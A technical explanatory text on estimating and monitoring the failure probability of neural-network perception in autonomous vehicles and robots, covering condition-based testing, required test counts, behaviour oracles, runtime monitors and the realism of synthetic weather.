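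Sets 3 and 4 are a better test because the conditions are no longer spread evenly within the cells. The predictions were less accurate there, and O'Brien and colleagues expect finer cells to help. They set any negative speed drawn from the bell curve to zero, so about 7% of the obstacles never move. This is probably one source of error, because the task failure rate for stationary obstacles may differ from the average of around 42% in the original tests with speeds between 0 and 1.

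The simulation was also favourable because the researchers had chosen the condition distributions, and so knew them exactly, and because the three variables described everything in the environment that affected the outcome. By contrast, two camera images can both count as "fog at night" and still differ in hundreds of ways that matter to the network. O'Brien and colleagues left such cases to later work.

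### Pedestrians in 60 contexts

In *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) studied this problem using real driving images. They measured the *recall* of a trained Faster R-CNN detector, the share of pedestrians it finds, on 10,000 of the 80,000 labelled images in the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, which covers the continental United States. They then used the results to predict the detector's recall in selected parts of the other 70,000 images.

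The labels and images supplied many possible features for defining the cells, including the weather, the time of day, the type of street, the brightness of the image and the number of pedestrians. Using them all would have produced mostly empty cells, so the researchers ranked them by *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another:

I(L, C) = sum over all l and c of p(l, c) × log [ p(l, c) / (p(l) × p(c)) ]

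Here l indicates whether the detector found the pedestrian, and c is the value of the feature. If the detector finds the same share of pedestrians at every level of brightness, then p(l, c) = p(l) × p(c), every logarithm is zero, and knowing the brightness does not help predict whether the detector will find a pedestrian.

The program first picks the feature with the highest value. When it scores the remaining features, it subtracts the information that each shares with those already picked. This avoids picking two features that carry the same information, such as image darkness and time of day.

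To decide how many features to keep, the researchers randomly split the 10,000 images in half, predicted the recall in one half from the other, and repeated this 50 times. The average error was smallest, at 0.63 percentage points, with three features: image brightness in ten steps, whether the pedestrian was on the road, and whether the scene was a city street, a residential street or a highway. Together they make 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 cells. For cells without test data, the researchers assumed that the detector misses every pedestrian.

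Weather was not among the six highest-ranked features, but fog could still cause the detector to fail. Mutual information is an average over the test set, so a condition that rarely occurs there scores low even if the detector fails in it almost every time. An assessor who used this method to choose the cells for a foggy coast road could end up with no cell for fog.

The new conditions were day and night, each with small and large groups of pedestrians. Recall varied between 47% and 87%, and predicted recall was off by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for pedestrians beside the road and by 2 to 5 points for those on it. All the predictions for pedestrians on the road were too low, which is the safe direction. They were low mainly because the test images contained 11,169 pedestrians beside the road but only 484 on it, so more of the cells for the road were empty. The researchers single out one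 prediction as clearly wrong, for large groups on the road at night, but only one of the 70,000 images was in that category.

These results support the assumption that failure rates within a cell stay stable, at least within one dataset. They provide less evidence about the condition distribution, because the researchers obtained it by counting pedestrians in the same images for which they predicted results. Before deployment, an assessor would have to estimate this distribution.

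The same 60 failure rates predicted failure less accurately on two datasets from other cameras, JAAD (scenes from North America and Europe) and Cityscapes (daytime scenes from German cities). The predictions were consistently off by around 10 percentage points, and never by less than 5. They were too low for JAAD and too high for Cityscapes, so an assessor could not correct them by a fixed amount without first testing the detector on labelled images from the new camera.

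### Very small cells

A cell such as "dark city street" contains both pedestrians who are easy to detect and pedestrians who are difficult to detect. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* avoids this mixture by dividing the input space itself into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. The paper calls its final result the *probability of misclassification per input*.

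It demonstrates the method on points in a square, from a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility. Each point has two coordinates and belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green lights. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two points of different classes, here 0.004013, and divide the square into slightly smaller cells. With sides of 0.004, there are 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
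2. Estimate the probability p of each cell from how densely the collected points lie around it.
3. Find the correct label of each cell, try random inputs from the cell, and count the share r that the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply p by r in each cell and add up the results.

Both p and r are estimates, so each has a variance. If they are independent, the variance of their product is r² × Var(p) + p² × Var(r) + Var(p) × Var(r). The sum of these variances over all cells is the variance of the final estimate, and adding 1.96 times its square root to the estimate gives an upper limit with 97.5% confidence. According to the paper, however, independence is hard to justify. For example, the probabilities of the cells must add up to 100%, so an overestimate in one cell means an underestimate elsewhere.

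| Data | Errors on the test set | Average over cells, all weighted equally | Average weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Invented points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Invented points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

For all three sets of points, the weighted estimate is lower than the error rate on the test set. This should worry an assessor, because the method assumes that the data follow the condition distribution, which would make the test error a direct estimate of the failure probability. The paper attributes the low figures to the robustness of these networks, but the method's treatment of empty cells is a more likely cause. These cells contain no collected point to show the correct label, so the program uses the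 label that the network assigns most often. If the network is wrong everywhere in an empty cell, the program counts no errors there. The gap is widest for the sparse data, as we would expect if this is the cause.

The paper also reports a variance of 0.000004 and an upper confidence limit of 0.4899% for the Siemens points, but its formula gives a limit of about 0.88% for that variance. The published limit is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation and the column heading is wrong.

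### From points to images

This method cannot cover every cell when the inputs are images. For a photograph of 32 × 32 pixels, splitting the range of each colour value just once would produce 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, cells. The paper therefore uses a second neural network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and forms the cells from those. It then tests only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At 0.43 and 6.74 seconds per cell, this takes about 20 and 43 hours. The two estimates of failure probability have no confidence limit. They are higher than the test errors because the method also tries small random changes to the pixels, to which these networks are sensitive.

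Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replace the most probable cells with a random sample so they can calculate a confidence limit. They surround each collected image with a small region of altered versions, draw some of these regions at random, and average their failure rates, weighting each by the region's estimated frequency.

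This seems to count the frequencies twice. If the images come from normal use, as the method assumes, common scenes already appear more often in the sample. Suppose 90% of scenes are clear, with a failure rate of 1%, and 10% are foggy, with a failure rate of 20%. The true failure probability is 2.9%. If clear and foggy scenes take up equal parts of the input space, the second weighting makes clear scenes count 81 times as much as foggy ones, and the estimate falls to 1.2%. The extra weights would be right if the images were spread evenly over the input space.

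Dong and colleagues tried the method on two robots. A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage, and a real ground vehicle had to recognise five traffic signs. Training against attacks lowered the estimated failure probability of the underwater vehicle's detector. On the ground vehicle, the same kind of training reduced the average precision on unaltered images from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, and they warn that such a loss can make a system less reliable overall.

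The small regions around each image do not cover the effects of weather, because haze changes the colour values by far more than the 0.1 that Dong and colleagues allowed for CIFAR-10. The method can therefore account for fog only if some of the collected images show it.

### How many tests are enough?

Safety-critical systems often have to fail so rarely that a tester may see no failures at all. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the tester needs enough tests to make this chance at most 5%:

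(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

A limit of 1% requires 299 tests without a failure, and a limit of one in a million requires the three million already mentioned. If one failure occurs, the required number of tests rises to about 4.7 / p.

Even a good network will often fail such a test. A network with a true failure probability of 0.5% gets through 299 tests without an error only 22% of the time, although it is twice as good as the limit of 1% requires. Wiesbrock gives a formula for choosing n so that a network with a failure probability of p will probably pass and one at the limit p₀ will probably not:

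n ≥ ( z₁ × √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) )² / (p₀ − p)²

The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of wrongly rejecting a good network and wrongly accepting a bad one. If both risks are 5%, both values are 1.645. With p = 0.5% and p₀ = 1%, the tester needs 3,129 tests, and the network can still pass if some of them fail. If the limit is one in a million and the network's failure probability is half that, the tester needs about 32 million tests.

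These numbers hold only if the tests are independent. A camera that takes ten images a second produces three million in 83 hours, but neighbouring images are almost identical, and the weather might be dry and clear the whole time. O'Brien and colleagues used only one image every three seconds from the JAAD videos to reduce this problem. At that rate, three million images would take 2,500 hours, and images from the same foggy morning would still not be independent.

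Evidence gathered before testing can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a network fails at most once in 10,000 inputs and wants to be 95% sure that it fails at most once in 1,000. Without the earlier evidence, this would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. To include that evidence cautiously, the assessor uses the probability distribution that supports the claim least among all those consistent with the 90%, which reduces the requirement to about 830 tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies this kind of worst-case reasoning to classifiers in vehicles, with separate probabilities for false alarms and missed objects. The reduction depends entirely on the 90%, which the assessor has to justify with other evidence, and the method still assumes that the tests are independent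 and that the distribution of operating conditions is stable.

The limit has to come from an analysis of the whole system. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues used a fault tree to trace the loss of a safe distance from an oil rig or wind turbine back to events such as a misclassified object. They suggest requiring the vehicle to be at least as safe as human divers or remote operators, but note that statistics on human performance may be lacking.

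### Using old tests at a new site

The re-weighting that corrected the two testers' scores for cats and dogs also lets an assessor reuse old test results at a new site. Wiesbrock warns that re-weighting changes the statistical significance of the results. The change can be large when a cell is common at the new site but rare in the old tests.

Suppose the 10,000 tests from the fog example had all succeeded. If conditions kept their old proportions, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.03%. But only 100 of the tests took place on foggy nights, and a network that fails on 3% of foggy nights would still pass all 100 about 5% of the time. Since foggy nights make up 8% of the new site, such a network would have a failure probability of 8% × 3%, or 0.24%, which the tests cannot rule out. The 10,000 tests therefore provide no more evidence than 1,250 tests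 in the new site's proportions. In general, the equivalent number of tests is the smallest value of nᵢ / pᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of tests in cell i and pᵢ is the cell's new probability.

### Estimating failures from fewer labels

Recording images during operation is easy, but someone has to label them before a tester can count the errors. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* refers to two methods that reduce the labelling work. Li and colleagues (2019) divide the images into groups and sample from each, while Guerriero and colleagues (2021) prefer images that the network has probably misclassified. The tester has to weight each labelled image so that such a preference does not distort the estimate.

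Suppose a network is confident about 90% of the recorded images and unsure about 10%. It is wrong on 0.2% of the confident group and 20% of the unsure group, so its overall failure probability is 2.18%. Labelling 1,000 images at random gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.46 percentage points. Labelling 500 from each group and weighting the results by 90% and 10% reduces the standard error to 0.25 points, which would otherwise take about 3,300 randomly chosen images. It also finds about 100 errors, compared with about 22 in the random sample of 1,000. If the network is confidently wrong in fog, the estimate is still correct on average, but the gain in precision is smaller because more of the errors lie in the confident group, which the tester samples at a lower rate.

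Researchers are still comparing ways to choose the images. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) examines selection methods when the data shift, and *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) repeats earlier work with language models for code.

### Which failures to look for

The formula also helps developers decide what to fix. Eliminating every error on foggy days would reduce the failure probability at the site where fog gathers at night by 2% × 6%, or 0.12 percentage points. Only halving the failure rate on foggy nights would reduce it by 8% × 10%, or 0.8 points. On the original test set, the first fix would reduce failures by 0.24 points and the second by 0.1, so developers who relied on the test score would choose the fix that helps less at this site.

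*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers should search for failures that users are likely to meet. It cites a 1984 study of conventional software by Adams, in which about a third of the bugs would each have taken around 5,000 years of normal use to appear. Finding such bugs takes effort but hardly makes the software more reliable. Similarly, finding an input that makes a neural network fail hardly improves reliability if that input almost never occurs. This can be true even of inputs that look realistic, because a realistic scene can still be extremely rare at a particular site.

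Testing only in the proportions of normal use would be inefficient for finding failures, since most tests would succeed. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose starting from images that are common and close to an error. A program would alter these images in natural-looking ways, guided by the changes that most increase the network's error. Developers would then retrain the network on the failures and estimate its failure probability again, repeating the process until that probability is low enough. The paper is a research plan with no results. For a safety-critical system, the search would also have to account for harm, because a rare failure that kills someone can matter more than a common one that makes a train brake unnecessarily.

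## Predicting failure while the system is running

At the site where fog gathers at night, the failure probability of 2.50% is an average over conditions in which the network fails on 0.5% to 20% of images. That average helps an assessor decide whether the network is good enough for the site. It is a poor guide to whether a vehicle already driving there can rely on the network now, because it is too high for a clear day and far too low for a foggy night.

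If the vehicle can measure both visibility and light, it can use the failure rate of its current cell instead. If it can measure only one of them, it can use the condition distribution to average over the other. Suppose the light sensor breaks in fog. It is night only 30% of the time at this site, but 80% of the foggy hours are dark, so the expected failure rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 6%, or 17.2%.

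A lookup like this requires a sensor for every condition and a tested failure rate for every cell. A *behaviour oracle* is a second model that predicts how well the network will perform in the current conditions, often from the same camera image the network receives.

### Searching for varied bad conditions

Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a thesis at Michigan State University, trains such oracles for object detectors in cars. An oracle has to learn from examples of bad conditions and their effects on the detector. Langford sorts the effects into three categories by the detector's recall:

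- *General loss*: recall over all objects falls by more than 5%.
- *Pedestrian loss*: overall recall holds up, but recall for pedestrians falls by more than 1%.
- *Harmless*: neither happens.

Random sampling produces these categories very unevenly. When Langford added random lens flares to images from Waymo's driving dataset, about 50 flares were harmless for every one that caused a general loss. Langford therefore uses an *evolutionary search*, which runs separately for each category:

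1. Create a random set of conditions. Synthetic rain, for example, has an angle, a density and an intensity.
2. Combine the settings of selected conditions and change some at random.
3. Apply each new condition to a set of images, run the detector and measure its recall.
4. Discard the conditions whose effect belongs to another category.
5. Compare the rest with an archive of earlier finds, keep those that differ most from their nearest neighbours there, and return to step 2.

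The result is an archive of conditions that vary widely but have the same kind of effect. For lens flare on Waymo, the search needed 1,409 candidates to fill three archives of 400 conditions each. Langford estimates that random sampling would have needed 24,233. The equally sized archives help with training, but an assessor can't use them to estimate a failure probability, because the search determines their proportions, not the conditions at any site.

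The oracle is itself a deep neural network. It separates the disturbance from the rest of the image, estimates the disturbance's settings, such as the density of the fog, and predicts the category from those settings. It therefore predicts the average effect of the condition rather than the outcome for a particular scene. For the same estimated raindrop, it makes the same prediction whether the drop covers a pedestrian or an empty pavement.

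### How accurate the oracles were

Langford tested the method on two public driving datasets, KITTI and Waymo, with a separate detector for each. The table gives the share of test cases that the oracles classified correctly after training on 1,200 archived conditions:

| Condition | Dataset | General loss | Pedestrian loss | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | KITTI | 98.5% | 90.1% | 76.4% |
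| Fog | Waymo | 97.8% | 81.1% | 76.4% |
| Lens flare | KITTI | 85.0% | 75.3% | 84.5% |
| Lens flare | Waymo | 80.4% | 40.3% | 80.3% |
| Raindrop on lens | KITTI | 89.3% | 79.2% | 88.3% |
| Raindrop on lens | Waymo | 77.0% | 52.8% | 88.4% |
| Rainfall | KITTI | 89.7% | 73.3% | 27.3% |
| Rainfall | Waymo | 82.1% | 60.7% | 36.0% |

The oracles recognised harmful fog well but raised many false alarms in rain. On KITTI, they classified 72.7% of the harmless rain as harmful. The effect of this error depends on how common harmless rain is. It was rare among Langford's random samples, where 19 out of 21 rain conditions caused a general loss, but the density and intensity of rain in those samples were drawn evenly from 0% to 100%. If 80% of the rain at a real site were harmless, the oracles would raise false alarms 58% of the time it rained.

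The figures for harmful conditions are harder to interpret because an oracle that mistakes a pedestrian loss for a general loss counts as wrong in the table, although it still gives a warning. The oracle scored 40.3% for lens flare on Waymo, so it missed at most 59.7% of those flares, and possibly far fewer.

Averaged over the three categories, the oracles trained on the archives did better than those trained on 1,200 random conditions for all four conditions on both datasets, partly because they raise alarms more often. In six of the eight comparisons, the oracle trained on random conditions did better on harmless cases. For lens flare on KITTI, with the categories weighted by their frequency in the random samples, the oracle trained on random conditions was right about 90% of the time and the archive-trained oracle 84%. But it misclassified 60% of the flares that caused only a pedestrian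 loss, compared with 25% for the archive-trained oracle, so its higher overall accuracy would be a bad reason to choose it.

A correct prediction of "harmless" means only that the condition makes the detector no worse than usual. Langford's detector already missed 30% of pedestrians and cyclists on unaltered KITTI images. The weather in these tests was synthetic, although Langford shows two images with real raindrops for which the oracle correctly predicted possible interference.

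### Slowing down or stopping a rover

Langford, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *MoDALAS*, connect an oracle to the control software of a rover, a vehicle 1.1 metres long that might carry tools around a construction site. The oracle's prediction determines what the rover does:

| Predicted loss of recall | Category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Little impact | None |
| 5% to 10% | Degraded | Drive more slowly and keep further from objects |
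| 10% or more | Compromised | Stop |

The software contains a *goal model*, a tree that breaks the goal of safe navigation into requirements a program can check. One requirement is that the rover drives cautiously whenever the oracle outputs "degraded". If the rover is still driving normally, the requirement fails, and the program looks up an action that would satisfy it.

In one scenario, a lorry raises a dust cloud as the rover approaches a worker. The oracle reports "degraded", and the program lowers the rover's maximum speed and increases its distance from objects. It restores both settings when the dust settles. In another, sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the camera, the oracle reports "compromised", and the program sets the maximum speed to zero until the glare has gone. The software must also time each change safely, because stopping during a fast turn could be dangerous.

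Some requirements include a tolerance so that sensor noise doesn't set off needless alarms. When the rover checks its braking power, tyre pressure should be 221 kPa, and the score falls steadily from 1 at that value to 0 at 14 kPa above or below it. Tyre friction has a similar score. The program takes the lower of the two and accepts anything above 0.5. In the published example the scores are 0.95 and 0.799, so the rover continues, whereas it would have had to act under a strict requirement. The oracle's categories have no such tolerance, so a predicted loss that fluctuates around 10% could make the rover stop and start repeatedly.

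MoDALAS is a proof of concept, and Covid restrictions prevented a full-scale trial on a construction site. In their scenarios, Langford and colleagues show how the software reacts to a correct prediction. They do not report how often the oracle was wrong, so it is unclear how often the rover would stop for harmless dust or drive on through harmful dust.

### A confidence score from live measurements

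Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance calculate a confidence score from measured conditions instead of training an oracle on images. They convert their fault tree for automated valet parking into a Bayesian network with a node for each event. Other nodes represent how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how uncertain the object detector is, and how adequately it has been tested. Experts fill in the first probability tables, and simulation data can later refine them.

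They estimate the detector's uncertainty with *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs the detector several times on the same image, each time with a few randomly chosen neurons switched off. If the outputs differ widely, the detector's uncertainty is high.

When fog thickens, the program first assigns the measured visibility to a class. It enters that class as evidence in the Bayesian network, which updates the probability that conditions are adequate for the detector, and with it the final score. Suppose the detector works with a probability of 99% in adequate conditions and 70% otherwise. With invented probabilities for each fog class, the calculation looks like this:

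| Measured visibility | Fog class | Conditions adequate | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 805–1,610 m | 95% | 97.6% |
| 300 m | 244–805 m | 80% | 93.2% |
| 150 m | 60–244 m | 40% | 81.6% |

In the last row, the score is 0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 70%. Because the score depends on the class, it drops by almost 12 percentage points when visibility falls from 245 to 243 metres, then stays the same down to 60 metres. Narrower classes would make the steps smaller but require more probabilities.

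The case study simulates a parking scenario in CARLA. A script changed the weather while the car drove, and the Bayesian network calculated confidence scores from the weather, the type of road and the car's speed. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do not compare the scores with the detector's actual errors. The case study therefore shows that the car can calculate a score as it drives, but not that a low score predicts failure.

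One input to the score is the coverage of the training data, which the method measures as the share of samples that show relevant scenarios. By this measure, 50 foggy images out of 100 give higher coverage than 10,000 out of a million, although the detector would probably learn more about fog from the 10,000.

### What the system can do with a warning

The simplest response is to restrict operation. If the vehicle at our foggy site stopped on all foggy nights, it would lose 8% of its operating time and avoid 64% of its failures. The failure probability during the remaining time would fall from 2.50% to 0.98%. If the monitor missed one foggy night in ten, this probability would be about 1.1%.

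Slowing down is less drastic than halting. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) uses the commands normal, slow and halt. A lower speed shortens the stopping distance. It also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor time to become more certain.

The system can also hand over control to a person or to a simpler component that engineers trust more. This takes time, and a driver cannot use a warning that comes immediately before impact, as happened in some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore trains models to forecast safety violations, such as a simulated aircraft straying too far from the centre line of a taxiway. In some of the tests, the models forecast three seconds ahead. A car travelling at 48 km/h covers about 40 metres in that time.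 By the formula from the NIST study, it needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on a wet road, so three seconds is enough only on the dry asphalt.

The system can switch to another network if one performs better in the current conditions. Paterson and colleagues tested two convolutional speed-sign networks, and 3B was more accurate than 3A above a haze level of about 0.7. A small error in the haze sensor would do little harm near that level, because the two networks are about equally accurate there. Langford also proposes a framework that combines behaviour oracles with networks retrained for bad conditions. But switching doesn't help when the image lacks the necessary information. Langford and colleagues point out that training on dust does not enable a network to find an obstacle that dust completely hides.

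O'Brien and colleagues instead limited the inputs of the network that controls their simulated robot. Collisions had occurred only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away, so they added a *safety function* that reports any goal beyond 37.97 inches to the network as 37.97. The robot could still reach the real goal, because it kept moving after it had reached the reported one. They ran 100,000 new simulations under the original test conditions:

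| Outcome | Without safety function | With safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.35% | 95.19% |
| Task failure | 4.18% | 4.81% |
| Harmful failure | 5.47% | 0.007% |

Harmful failures fell from about 5,470 to about 7 per 100,000 runs. Successes also increased, although O'Brien and colleagues had expected a safety function only to prevent harm. When given a nearer goal, the network waited for the obstacle to pass and then moved the robot as far forward as it could, often far enough to reach the real goal.

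With only seven collisions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.014%, and this estimate applies only to the conditions in which the researchers had found the original failures. They designed the function by hand after testing had revealed a single, clear boundary. There is no comparable number to cap for a camera in fog, although a car could cap its speed in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future systems could learn such functions and use different ones for different conditions.

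### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

Many networks produce a confidence value with each output, but an object detector gives one only for the objects it reports. If it misses a pedestrian, there is no low score to serve as a warning, and the output can be the same as for an empty road. A behaviour oracle can still warn when fog is thick enough to make missed pedestrians likely.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs instead measure how much an image differs from those used in training. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes monitors based on *conformal anomaly detection*. In the method's basic form, a program scores each image for strangeness and compares the score with those of, say, 1,000 ordinary images held back from training. It raises an alarm if fewer than ten of those images are at least as strange. About 1% of ordinary images will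 set off the alarm, which at ten images a second means about six false alarms a minute unless the monitor waits for several strange images in a row.

Unfamiliar and harmful conditions overlap only partly. A raindrop in the corner of the lens may be new to the network without affecting its output, while thick fog may hide every pedestrian even if the network was trained on foggy images. Langford and colleagues consider it an advantage that behaviour oracles predict a particular measure of performance, such as loss of recall, because this makes it easier to choose a suitable response.

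### When the oracle is wrong

An oracle is also a learned model, so it can be wrong about conditions missing from its training data. One trained only on fog, rain and lens flare may output "harmless" when smoke drifts across the road. An oracle that uses the same camera as the network can also fail at the same time and for the same reason.

Langford and colleagues partly answer this by limiting what they claim. Their oracles are for "known unknowns", conditions that engineers can describe and simulate but whose effect on the network they don't know. The evolutionary search helps within this range because it finds examples that random sampling would seldom find. It can't produce examples of a condition, such as smoke, that nobody has written a program to simulate.

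The oracle's task may also be easier than the network's, since recognising thick fog takes less detail than finding a pedestrian in it. In Langford's design, the oracle estimates the condition as well as its effect, so its result can be checked. For example, if the oracle reports light fog while a visibility sensor measures 80 metres, at least one of them is wrong.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs could cover some of the conditions missing from the oracle's training, but it is often a learned model too. Collins Aerospace proposes monitors based on different information, such as GPS and inertial sensors, which fog doesn't affect. GPS can show that a vehicle has misjudged its position, but not that a pedestrian is standing in front of it. Collins Aerospace also proposes formal proofs for the software that chooses between monitors and responses.

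Adding a second monitor helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful conditions independently, together they miss only 1%. The score that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance calculate doesn't depend on the camera image for its weather readings, but it can't detect dirt on the lens, because the dirt doesn't change the reading of a separate visibility sensor.

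### False alarms and missed failures

Any monitor with an adjustable alarm level has to trade missed failures against false alarms. Suppose a vehicle drives for 10,000 minutes, and conditions are harmful during 200 of them. A sensitive setting flags 90% of the harmful minutes and 10% of the harmless ones. A strict setting flags 70% and 2%:

| Setting | Harmful minutes flagged | Harmful minutes missed | False alarms, in minutes |
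|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 180 | 20 | 980 |
| Strict | 140 | 60 | 196 |

With the sensitive setting, the monitor is right 90% of the time in both kinds of condition, but about 84% of the minutes it flags are false alarms because harmless minutes are much more common. This setting avoids 40 missed minutes but adds 784 minutes of false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed minute is at least 20 times as bad as a minute of false alarm.

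Sharifi compares monitors by their F3 score, which combines both kinds of error:

F3 = 10 × flagged / (10 × flagged + 9 × missed + false alarms)

Here "flagged" and "missed" refer to harmful minutes. The sensitive setting scores 0.61 and the strict one 0.66, so a developer going by the F3 score would choose the strict setting. The formula gives a missed minute nine times the weight of a false alarm. That weight is far too low if a missed minute could kill a pedestrian and a false alarm only delays a delivery.

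The right weight also depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Stopping a rover on a construction site causes a short delay, but stopping a car on a motorway can cause a crash. A system with several responses can use a different alarm level for each, slowing down at the first sign of trouble and stopping only when the evidence is strong.

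## Whether results from modelled conditions hold in real ones

Most of the failure rates and behaviour oracles described so far depend on computer-generated weather. For these results to hold at a real site, the model of operating conditions has to include the variables that affect the network and give them the right probabilities. The test images also have to resemble what the camera will record, and the failure rate in each cell has to stay the same between testing and operation.

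An assessor should check each of these links separately because errors can cancel out. At the site where fog gathers at night, foggy nights are estimated to contribute 8% × 20%, or 1.6 percentage points, to the failure probability. If foggy nights actually made up only 4% of the images and the network failed on 40% of them, they would still contribute 1.6 points. The estimated total would look right, but it would be too low in a foggier year.

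The probabilities are the easiest to check. A vehicle on trial runs can log visibility and light, and the assessor can compare how often each cell occurs with the probability the model gives it. To look for a missing variable, the assessor can check whether the failure rate within one cell varies with something the model leaves out, such as the number of days since the lens was last cleaned. If the rate rises with that number, the model needs a variable for dirt. Repeating the tests with a second camera shows whether the failure rates are stable. They were not when O'Brien and colleagues tried their predictions on images from other cameras.

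To check how realistic synthetic images are, a tester runs the network on real and synthetic images from the same cell. Measuring a failure rate of about 20% to within five percentage points takes about 250 independent real images. Collecting that many is manageable for ordinary rain but difficult for dense fog.

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, propose turning such checks into requirements that are either met or not, using a driverless regional train as their example. They start from a list of known weaknesses of AI systems, including problems with synthetic data, and break each one down until engineers can measure it. A requirement might be that the train detector's miss rate for obstacles is at most two percentage points higher in real fog than in synthetic fog. They warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence,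 because it may be unclear how the threshold affects the safety of the whole train.

### What computed weather leaves out

The uniform haze in *DeepCert* is reasonable for a small picture of one sign, since the whole sign is at the same distance, but not for a street. In evenly spread fog, the share of contrast that an object loses depends on its distance d:

e = 1 − exp(−3d / V)

Here V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 150 metres, a pedestrian loses 18% of the contrast at 10 metres, 63% at 50 metres and 86% at 100 metres. A uniform haze that removes 63% of the contrast would be right for a pedestrian at 50 metres, far too thick for one at 10 metres and too thin for one at 100 metres. A program that uses the formula therefore needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A simulator has these distances, but for a photograph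 they have to be measured with a laser scanner or estimated.

Besides drawing streaks across the image, rain leaves droplets on the lens and causes reflections from the road. Pettersen and Zhu cite work by Uřičář and colleagues on these two effects. A droplet blurs the same patch of every frame until something removes it, so a pedestrian can stay hidden for several seconds. At night, a wet road reflects headlights and signals, and a detector may mistake the reflection of a red light for a second red light.

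Real weather also changes the light before the camera adjusts its exposure. In bright fog, the camera may shorten the exposure, which makes a dark figure even darker. A program that adds haze to a finished photograph keeps the exposure that suited clear air. It also leaves the people without umbrellas and the cars with their headlights off.

A physics-based simulator can reproduce many of these effects because it calculates the scene and the light before it produces the image. But a network trained on photographs may perform worse on the simulator's graphics even on a clear day. Vassilev and colleagues applied detectors trained on COCO photographs to images from CARLA. If such a detector misses a stop sign in simulated fog, the cause could be the fog, the graphics or both, so an assessor should first compare its results on clear simulated and clear real images. The NIST team used its road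 tests only for a qualitative check, which can confirm that an obstruction delays recognition but not that simulated fog has the same effect as real fog of the same density.

Generative models learn from photographs what bad weather looks like, so they can add puddles and reflections without anyone programming the optics. But they may also alter objects that should stay the same, and their strength settings have no physical unit.

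*Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) presents CascadeRS, a generator that adds wet surfaces as well as rain. Its tests use *segmentation* networks, which label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The networks generally performed closer to their clear-weather level with two earlier kinds of synthetic rain than with CascadeRS. The paper considers CascadeRS more useful because it is a harder test, but a harder test can mislead an assessor just as much. If a network misses 5% of pedestrians in real rain, a test in which it misses 15% is no better a guide than one in which it misses 2%.

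The results after training are better evidence that the generated rain is realistic. Networks trained with rain from CascadeRS became more robust to real rain, with little effect on their performance in clear weather. The gains were largest for ground surfaces such as roads and pavements, as we would expect if earlier synthetic rain had left out the wetness. A separate test with an object detector covered only eight classes, including cars and people but none of these surfaces. The improvement shows that the generated rain shares some useful features with real rain, but a network could still fail at quite different rates in the two.

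Another way to check realism is to compare modelled images directly with real ones. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, does this for synthetic rain and snow, using two measures of appearance for each. On each measure, every level of severity has to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images. This rules out some badly exaggerated weather. As *CrowdCC* acknowledges, the comparison does not test whether the networks would rank in the same order in real weather. Similar-looking images can affect a network very differently, as Ghalan and colleagues found with their physical fog formula.

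### The same networks in synthetic and real weather

In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared about 200 image classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic changes often did not carry over to natural ones. They measured robustness by how much better a network did on the changed images than its accuracy on the standard test set would predict. Their natural changes were mostly new photographs and video frames, not bad weather. The finding is therefore a reason for caution about synthetic tests in general, but it does not show how well performance in synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog.

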